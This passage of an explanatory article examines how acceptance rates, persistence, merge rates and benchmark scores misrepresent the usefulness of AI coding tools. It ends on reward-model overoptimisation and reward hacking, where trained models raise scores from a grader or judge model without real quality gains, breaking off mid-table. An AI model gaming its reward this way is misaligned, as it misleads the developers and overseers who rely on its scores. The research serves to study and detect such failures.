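The researchers had not expected acceptance to do better than persistence. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites most of it.

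The result also depends partly on the denominator. When persistence is measured as a share of accepted suggestions, a programmer who accepts one suggestion a month and keeps it scores 100% but has received almost no help. Persistence correlates much more strongly with perceived productivity when measured as a share of suggestions shown, reaching 0.23 for suggestions still mostly unchanged after 30 seconds. Even the best measure, with a correlation of 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity.

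### Feeling productive and being productive

The survey measured how productive people felt, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that this may differ from how productive they were. Someone who likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it higher, whether or not it saves time. People may also remember a suggestion that saved them ten minutes and forget the seconds they spent reading each of hundreds of bad ones. The study had no comparison group working without Copilot, so it couldn't measure how much time Copilot saved.

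Other experiments have found large differences between how people feel about AI tools and how fast they work with them. Ziegler and colleagues cite one in which participants liked Copilot, although it had no measurable effect on how long tasks took. In METR's experiment, experienced developers were slower with AI tools but still felt 20% more productive, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026).

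GitHub was less careful when it presented the survey to the public. Its *Research* announced that using Copilot "correlates with improved developer productivity", without the word "perceived". A later version in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, lists "a big impact on developer productivity" among its key insights. It cites a separate experiment that found large time savings, but its own data support only a claim about perceived productivity.

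### The denominator problem

An acceptance rate can rise because the suggestions get better or because the software shows fewer of them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a new model for Tab, the suggestion feature of the code editor Cursor, that made 21% fewer suggestions than the old model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

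If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept 303. Users would ignore 487 unwanted suggestions instead of 700. That is a real improvement for anyone who finds the interruptions distracting, and Jackson and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a high rate. But the number of accepted suggestions rose by only 1%, so a 28% higher acceptance rate does not mean 28% more useful help.

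Cursor got this result with reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. Jackson and colleagues explain it with a simplified rule. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the user has a probability p of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

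0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. For any reward a for an accepted suggestion and penalty b for a rejected one, the threshold is b / (a + b). A company can therefore raise its acceptance rate just by increasing the penalty.

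Suppose a programmer reaches 100 points where the software could make a suggestion. At 40 of them the suggestion has a 10% chance of success, at 30 it has a 30% chance, and at the other 30 it has a 60% chance:

| Threshold | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 31 | 31% | 6.0 |
| 25% | 60 | 27 | 45% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10.5 |

The suggestions are equally good in all three rows. The highest threshold nearly doubles the acceptance rate, but the programmer gets 13 fewer useful suggestions.

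JetBrains has measured this trade-off in its programming tools. De Moor and colleagues trained a filter to hide suggestions that users would probably reject, then compared randomly chosen groups of users with and without it. The acceptance rate rose by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin, but the share of all code that came from accepted suggestions fell by 10% to 14%.

Those falls were not statistically significant, as each test had fewer than 300 users. De Moor and colleagues found stronger evidence in a test with 3,511 users, where they tried a milder model that decides whether to request a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, but the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%. Both changes were significant.

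The same problem arises outside programming. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% refers only to answered messages, staff used about 4% of all the drafts. If it refers to all messages, nearly every reply started from a draft.

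### Which threshold saves time

The right threshold depends on how long a suggestion takes to check. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the time a programmer needs with and without it. If we ignore loading time and assume that a rejected suggestion doesn't change how long the code takes to write, showing the suggestion saves time when:

p × (writing time − editing time) > checking time

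Suppose some code takes 40 seconds to write by hand, and an accepted suggestion takes eight seconds to tidy up, so accepting it saves 32 seconds before counting the time spent checking it. If checking takes eight seconds, the suggestion is worth showing when p is above 8/32, or 25%, the same threshold as in Cursor's example. If checking takes 16 seconds, p has to be above 50%. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from Copilot's usage data, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation, so they relied on the predicted chance of acceptance alone.

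"When to Show a Suggestion?" uses records from 535 programmers at Microsoft to estimate what would have happened if Copilot had hidden 52.9% of its suggestions. It estimates that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, and says this is probably an overestimate. The estimate is too high because of a mistake in the formula. By the paper's own figures, programmers would have accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, or 4.6 out of every 100 that Copilot originally showed. Subtracting these from the original 22.5 acceptances leaves 17.9 acceptances from 47.1 suggestions, a rate of 38%. The paper's formula instead subtracts 4.6% of the acceptances.

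The rate would still have risen by more than two-thirds, but programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. That might have saved them time, depending on how long they spent on the rest.

### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

A company can also raise the rate by splitting suggestions into pieces, as Ziegler and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a programmer accepts three of ten suggestions. If the software splits each suggestion in half and shows the second half only after the programmer accepts the first, the programmer will accept six and still reject seven. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the programmer ends up with the same code and presses Tab twice as often.

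Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a system that chose suggestions by their chance of acceptance would tend to pick fragments. They trained a model on the Microsoft data to predict acceptance from the suggestion and the code before it. They then used the model to score every possible opening of correct solutions to 164 short Python problems, from the first word or symbol to the complete solution. A programmer would normally want the complete solution.

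When the model had only the problem description, the openings it ranked highest were spread evenly across lengths. When it also had the first one to three lines of the solution, it often ranked a very short opening highest. For more than 60 of the problems, the top-ranked opening was in the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token, such as "return".

No programmers used these suggestions, and the preference may partly reflect the kinds of suggestions that Copilot was already showing. But GitHub came to a similar conclusion about Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

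GitHub now also measures how many characters users accept and keep, along with how quickly suggestions appear, how often Copilot shows one, and other signs of whether it interrupts people's work. It says its newer model has a 12% higher acceptance rate and that users accept and keep 20% more characters. If the model shows as many suggestions as before, each accepted one leaves about 7% more text in the code on average.

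Counting characters, by contrast, encourages longer suggestions. An early version of the model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long suggestions full of unnecessary comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for them. Using both measures makes it harder to improve the figures just by changing the length of suggestions.

### How acceptance depends on the person

Acceptance also varies with the developer and the work. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to be ones shown to developers who had accepted more in the past. It found a similar pattern for projects, so some of the difference may come from the work rather than the developer.

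In the Copilot study, American users accepted 23.5% of the same model's suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours. The difference came mostly from who was working. People who mainly programmed at weekends accepted a larger share, while those who normally worked on weekdays accepted a smaller share than usual at weekends. A company that attracts more hobbyists could therefore see its acceptance rate rise without any change to its product.

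Acceptance depends even more on what someone is doing at the moment. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing, such as thinking about new code or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%. Product records don't normally contain this information.

A high acceptance rate can also mean that people aren't checking. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool called Clover, which suggests one line of code at a time. As an attention check, Clover occasionally suggested a line that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as subtracting from a counter that should go up. Students weren't told about these checks, and they failed one if they accepted the line.

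Students who pressed Tab to accept more suggestions failed far more of these checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Some correlation was inevitable, because anyone who accepts everything also accepts the bad lines. But students who accepted many suggestions because they recognised good ones would still have rejected the bad ones, so the result suggests that a high acceptance rate often reflected a habit of pressing Tab.

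The correlation between Tab acceptance and the number of tests a student's finished program passed was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a class of this size. Failing the attention checks was also only weakly related to the final result, perhaps because students could correct a bad line later. These were beginners working on one exercise, so professionals may behave differently.

But experience doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors: one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated vaccination advice, one played down a possible blood clot, and one missed signs that a child had diabetic ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening.

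Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 65% missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The figures imply that at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit does not prove that the doctor checked the important part.

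The doctors' specificity, the share of faulty drafts they caught, was about one-third. If they had sent all 14 sound drafts and two-thirds of the faulty ones, the acceptance rate would have been 93%, and about 16% of the messages sent would have contained an error. The patients were fictitious, and doctors might be more careful with real ones. But they might be less careful if errors were rarer than four in 18, since people tend to stop checking software that is usually right.

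### What to measure alongside acceptance

Several other measures can help to explain an acceptance rate:

| Measure | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retained text | Exposes suggestions that people accept and then delete | Mistakes that nobody notices also remain |
| Later edits | Indicates how much repair the text needed | People also edit good text to suit their taste |
| Time to verify | Captures the cost of reading suggestions, including bad ones | A long pause may have nothing to do with the suggestion |
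| Errors caught | Estimates the users' specificity | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Randomised comparison of task outcomes | Measures whether the tool helps | Takes many people, and short tasks may not resemble normal work |

Measuring how much of a suggestion people keep can give a very different result from counting how often they accept one. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the AI's draft for 58% of the 919 messages they sent, but only 43% of the replies that started from a draft used more than a tenth of it. By that stricter standard, the AI contributed to about 25% of the messages.

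For code, 15 minutes is a reasonable time to wait before measuring how much of a suggestion remains. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 edits and found that programmers usually either kept a suggestion almost whole or removed it, and that edits dropped sharply after 15 minutes. Bugs may take much longer to appear, so a second check after weeks or months is useful for important code.

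Editing rates are hard to compare between people. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes, but the averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low rate could mean that the notes were good or that the doctor barely read them. Planting errors in notes used for a training exercise would help show whether doctors read them carefully, without putting patients at risk.

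The most direct evidence comes from randomly assigning people to work with different tools, or none, and measuring the results. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, did this with 243 programmers, most of them students. Some participants got suggestions as they typed and others used a chat window. These are the results for three models, which are now old:

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Change in time per task, compared with no AI |
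|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds faster |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds faster |

The times combine both kinds of help, and people without AI averaged 400 seconds. People accepted suggestions from the larger CodeLlama model least often, yet they finished tasks faster with it than with the smaller one. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller model, so persistence matched the time savings better than acceptance did. In the Copilot study, however, the persistence of accepted suggestions was unrelated to how productive people felt.

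Only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. The two CodeLlama models' acceptance rates did not differ significantly. Each version of a tool had only about 25 to 35 users. When completion times vary this much, a company would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a saving of one minute per task.

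## Reading merge rates for AI-written code

Coding agents now open whole pull requests, and anyone can see on GitHub which ones projects merge. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compares five agents using AIDev, a public collection of AI-written pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had the highest average merge rate, at 83%, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent (not the code-suggestion tool) had the lowest, at 45%.

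These averages give each type of task equal weight, however rare it is. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, provides counts for the same pull requests, along with a sample written by people:

| Author | Pull requests | Average over task types | Share of all pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 66% | 59% |
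| Devin | 4,827 | 55% | 54% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 45% | 43% |
| People | 4,027 | – | 76% |

Claude Code's two rates differ because the average gives its eight changes to build settings (88% merged) the same weight as its 250 new features (57% merged). Both columns also count pull requests still open when the data ended in mid-2025 as failures.

By these figures, Codex's code was merged more often than people's and almost twice as often as Copilot's. The agents may differ in quality, but they also differ in who decides whether to merge their code, where they submit it and what people ask them to do.

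### Who merges the change

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes, which are changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. Six agents had submitted them to 582 projects. The projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes that were no longer open.

Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open them from the account of the person running the agent, who often has the right to merge. The person who ran the agent merged 81% of the accepted Codex fixes, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's.

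People merged 209 of 306 such fixes within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comments. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound waves, merged a Codex fix in four minutes. The fix was meant to store data so the program wouldn't have to recompute it. The new code looks for stored data but never saves any, so the program still repeats the work.

People who run an agent from their own account can also discard a bad attempt before opening a pull request, which keeps it out of the merge rate's denominator. If a bot account publishes its attempts immediately, the bad ones all count.

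Self-merging can't be the whole explanation, though. Cursor had the highest share of self-merges among accepted fixes, but projects merged only 42% of its fixes, compared with 50% of Copilot's.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of them. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. These closures accounted for 37 of the 480 rejections, and no person had written anything in 26 of them. Some of these may be false fails.

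In the larger collection, 90.6% of all pull requests and 98.2% of those from Codex had no review comments, according to Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran. A reviewer can read a change without commenting, so this doesn't measure how many went unread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) estimated how often people reviewed merged changes in open-source AI projects. The rate was about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and typically 8.1 points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

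### Which projects receive the change

The best predictor of whether a project would merge an agent's performance fix was how it had treated agents before. Qi and colleagues calculated the share of earlier agent pull requests that each project had merged by the time the new fix arrived:

| Earlier agent pull requests merged | Fixes | Share of fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 165 | 33% |
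| Between 40% and 91% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 91% | 255 | 84% |

An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose agents A and B write equally good code. Welcoming projects merge 90% of the pull requests from either agent, and strict projects merge 40%. Each agent submits 100 pull requests, but A works mostly in welcoming projects and B mostly in strict ones:

| | Welcoming projects | Strict projects | Total merged |
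|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% |

The 30-point gap comes entirely from how each agent's pull requests were divided between the two kinds of project. With an equal split, both agents would have had a merge rate of 65%.

The real gap between Codex and Copilot also shrinks in some kinds of project. For this comparison, Qi and colleagues used each project's merge rate on all its other agent pull requests, including later ones:

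| Project's merge rate for other agent work | Codex fixes merged | Copilot fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 32% | 37% |
| 40% to 67% | 53% | 32% |
| 67% to 79% | 63% | 69% |
| 79% to 91% | 68% | 64% |
| Over 91% | 96% | 79% |
| All projects | 73% | 50% |

Copilot trailed Codex by 23 points overall but did better in two of the five groups. However, a project's merge rate depends on more than how lenient its maintainers are. They may also write clearer requests, and the rate includes other work by the same agent. If an agent submits bad code to a project for months, the project's merge rate falls, and comparing only projects with similar rates then hides some of the agent's weakness.

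The content of a fix also matters. Qi and colleagues gave a judge model 40 pairs of fixes without indicating which had been merged. Each pair contained one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, and its explanations often cited unnecessary components in the rejected one, such as a new cache. Across all the fixes, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. Whether a fix came with tests made no detectable difference.

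Comparing work by the same people in the same projects removes much of the distortion. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study that made this comparison for Claude Code and found that projects merged its pull requests less often than the same people's other work.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) shows how much such a restriction can change a comparison of two models. Claude Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%. Yet among 8,686 pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, projects merged 91.7% of those that named Opus and 89.2% of those that named Fable. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, Opus's lead fell from 2.6 points to 0.9, well within the margin of error. Much of the original lead came from differences between the people who used each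 model.

### What people ask the agents to do

Projects merge some kinds of work more readily than others. In the comparison by Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, Codex's merge rate was 92% for documentation and 68% for performance improvements. Copilot's rates for the same two types were 61% and 27%.

An agent that mostly edits documentation should therefore look better than one that mostly speeds up programs. But the mix of tasks doesn't explain the gap between Codex and Copilot. Codex's merge rate was at least 23 points higher in every type of task, and Copilot's would still have been about 43% with Codex's mix.

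But the labels are broad. A "fix" can correct a spelling mistake or a bug that appears only when two processes interfere with each other. If developers give one agent the easy bugs and another the hard ones, adjusting for the label won't account for the difference in difficulty.

### How much room the rate has to move

If a new model halves the number of pull requests that a project rejects, a merge rate of 60% rises to 80%, but a merge rate of 94% rises only to 97%.

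The second increase is also harder to detect. Hua estimates that a study needs roughly 650 to 1,500 developers who switch models to have a good chance of detecting a change of three points. For most model releases, the public data don't include that many.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers who adopt a new model first may be more skilled than others, or may save it for harder tasks, which makes the model's effect hard to isolate. An interruption in access to Fable 5 in June 2026 helped with the first problem. Three days after Anthropic released the model, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from all customers. Access returned 19 days later.

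Anthropic's Claude Code can add a line to pull requests to credit the model. Hua used this line to identify 297 developers who had used Fable in those first three days. They used Fable for 82% of their pull requests with this line, then for under 1% during the suspension, when most switched to Opus 4.8. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the control group to remove changes that affected everyone. In an invented example, Fable's users have 94% of their pull requests merged while they have the model and 91% while they don't. Over the same days, the control group's rate goes from 93% to 92%, perhaps because of a holiday. The estimated effect of access to Fable is:

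(94% − 91%) − (93% − 92%) = 2 points

This is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension. Hua's version adjusts for each developer's usual merge rate and for each calendar day. It compares the suspension with the period before it and with the period after it, then averages the two differences. A pull request counted as successful if the project merged it within seven days.

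Access to Fable raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers used Fable for 27% of their pull requests after it returned, so this understates the effect on the pull requests where they used it. Adjusting for use gives an estimate of 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

Hua also compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable's release. Nobody had Fable in either period, so the true effect should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger than the main result, which suggests that the method can't reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

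The main estimate also covers little of these developers' work, since only about 7% of their pull requests during the suspension carried a line crediting Claude. When Hua included all their pull requests, the estimate was +0.5 points, but Fable had written so few of them that even a large benefit would have been hard to detect.

A second, more precise analysis follows 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five releases between April and September 2026. It compares their merge rate in the week before each release with the week after. The rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. For the releases where Anthropic published both models' scores, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The result is weaker evidence of cause because these developers chose when to switch. The merge rate also fell slightly among developers who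 stayed with another model.

### Who had merged these changes

Hua then checked who had merged 2,019 pull requests sampled from the suspension study. Authors had merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Even authors with no public connection to the project usually merged their own work, probably using permissions that GitHub doesn't make public. The typical pull request was merged in under half an hour.

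The merge rate also had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of those developers had all of theirs merged.

These merges are very different from METR's blind reviews, in which maintainers rejected about a third of even the human-written patches. Developers who merge their own pull requests have usually decided the work is finished before opening them.

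### Three explanations for the flat merge rate

Perhaps the benchmark gain doesn't matter for ordinary work, because the older model could already do it. Two other measures support this, and both had more room to improve. About 19% of the pull requests that ran automated checks failed at least one, and upgrades changed this by only +0.3 points (interval −1.4 to +2.0). The share merged within an hour started at about 77% and didn't rise. SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks also make it uncertain how much better the newer models were.

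The newer models may also have helped in ways that a merge rate doesn't measure. Suppose a developer needs five rounds of corrections and 40 minutes to get a good change with the old model, but two rounds and 15 minutes with the new one. The developer merges the change in both cases, so both models score 100%.

If developers used the time they saved to do more work, the number of merged pull requests should rise. After upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. The paper's title is too strong because these data don't rule out a 10% gain, which would be valuable to most companies.

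The third explanation is that developers kept the hard tasks for themselves. Hua considers this the main reason and cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. After an upgrade, pull request descriptions were about as long and mentioned about as many files as before, which suggests that developers didn't start assigning harder tasks. But the upgrade analysis ends a week after each release, and people may need longer to learn what a new model can do.

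The merge rate would be much the same under all three explanations. Because engineers were merging their own changes in nearly every case, a flat rate is only weak evidence that the models were equally useful. It is better evidence against expecting an 11-point benchmark lead to produce anything like an 11-point rise in merged work. To separate the explanations, a company could randomly assign one of two models to each task, including tasks its engineers would normally do themselves. It could then record the time spent and have other engineers review the results without knowing which model was used.

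*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports evidence consistent with Hua's from a company that had told its developers to double their output. As developers used AI more, their output of pull requests rose to about 1.5 times its earlier rate. The gain was not clearly larger after any of three releases of leading models. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The merge rate at such a company could stay steady while reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

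### What happens after a merge

A merged change may still fail to do what its description claims. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and measured the speed before and after. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three helped less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers chose fixes that came with tests and were practical to rerun, so these proportions may not hold for other merged fixes.

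They also used a simpler procedure to rerun 23 rejected fixes that included a measurement. Only six reproduced the claimed improvement. Ten were at least partly faster, but two of those broke something else. Many of the rejections therefore seem to have been right, even if nobody checked the claims at the time.

Kraishan looked at what happened to merged changes over the next 90 days. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble:

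| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate. Codex therefore leads on both this measure and merge rate, which is some evidence that its high merge rate doesn't come only from lenient owners.

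This measure is loose, though. Kraishan searched for later commits, or saved sets of changes, to the file that each pull request had changed most, and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. This can count reverts of other people's changes to the same file, so files that change often will have higher rates. It also misses bad code that developers quietly rewrite. Hua counted only pull requests that had "revert" in the title and identified the change they undid. By that definition, developers reverted 0.3% of merged changes within 30 days, and the figure was the same for Fable and Opus.

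Codex's advantage may also depend on which projects its changes came from. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, but those projects had only 9,750 agent pull requests. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes must have come from other projects, where reverts may be rarer regardless of who or what wrote the code.

Measures of maintenance are just as sensitive to the choice of denominator. Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file for every 100 lines in the original pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but most of Claude Code's apparent tenfold advantage comes from its larger pull requests. Its typical pull request changed 495 lines and the typical human one changed 52, so both medians correspond to between two and three later commits.

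To assess security, Kraishan searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written directly into a program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its much longer pull requests had more lines in which a pattern could appear.

The search finds patterns that may not be actual vulnerabilities, and a small mistake in the search can greatly change the count. An early version of one rule matched ordinary import statements and inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The search also can't find flaws that depend on how several parts of a program work together.

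### From merged code to finished work

A project can merge many more changes without delivering much more to its users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare the effects of successive generations of AI tools. By the time developers had adopted autonomous agents, their commits had risen by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by only 30%.

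The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar contrast inside companies. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for tracking engineering work, says their preliminary results cover 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. AI tools made coding faster with no apparent loss of quality, but they found no significant increase in the number of features shipped and no visible shift towards more valuable work.

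Jellyfish suggests that writing code may not be the main limit for many teams, since they also have to agree on requirements, review changes, test them and deploy them. Engineers may also use the time they save for repairs and better tests, which wouldn't count as new features. A company could check where its delays are by measuring how long requests wait at each stage. If finished pull requests spend three days waiting for review, an agent that writes them an hour faster will barely change the delivery date.

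## Checking whether optimisation has broken the measure

Developers use pass and acceptance rates to improve AI systems as well as to judge them. They keep the version with the highest score, or train a system to raise its score. Either way, a grader that was accurate on ordinary outputs may be much less accurate on the outputs of the optimised system.

### What happens when a developer picks the highest score

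Suppose an output's score is the sum of its quality and an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone:

score = quality + feature

The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. An evaluator who checks random outputs will find that the score is right on average, because the feature averages zero.

Now a developer generates 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can reach the top by being good or by having a lot of the feature, and the winner usually has some of both. The gain divides in proportion to the variances:

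gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of feature)

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If both variances are 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The winner's score is therefore 2.50 above average and its quality is 1.25 above average. If the feature's variance is 4, quality makes up only a fifth of the gain:

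| | Feature variance 1 | Feature variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16: rise in score | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Best of 16: rise in quality | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| Best of 1,000: rise in score | 4.58 | 7.25 |
| Best of 1,000: rise in quality | 2.29 | 1.45 |

The worse grader produces a larger rise in score but a smaller rise in quality. Its errors average zero on random outputs, but its score for the highest-scoring of 16 outputs overstates that output's quality by 3.16.

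### Why training can do more damage than selection

In this model, quality always rises a little when the developer generates more outputs to select from, because the feature doesn't reduce quality.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can lower quality if the score rewards a feature that is negatively correlated with quality. For example, if the feature has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores 2.85 above average, but its quality is 0.22 below average.

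Training can go further, because it isn't limited to outputs that the original system was likely to produce. Suppose padding a chatbot's answers adds 3 to the feature and takes 1 from quality. The score rises by 2, so training makes the padding more common. If more padding has the same effect, training will keep raising the score and lowering quality until something stops it.

### How far a score can be pushed

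In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this exchange. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the newly trained reward models, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

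The stand-in's score rose at first and later fell, even as the learned grader's score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Two formulas fit the stand-in's score well:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from the original's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

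Independent noise, as in the simple model above, can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, it may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where length helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original system only had the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier, and did not improve the trade-off. Because a model supplied the "human" preferences, the experiment leaves out the error that arises when real people prefer the wrong answer.

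Some newer methods train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

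How much optimisation a grader can withstand depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain in quality that is roughly proportional to:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the divergence that the developer allows, equal to d². Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation can't add quality and may reduce it. More data helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the formula closely fitted the best quality achieved. Aouad and colleagues tested selection and an idealised form of training, so the result still needs checking with real training and human preferences.

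These curves don't give a safe stopping point for other systems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of such experiments, warns against fitting one law to studies with different tasks, graders and measures. A developer has to measure the curve for each system.

### Training against a judge model

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for judge models. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models not used in training then applied the same criteria to the same answers.

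With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
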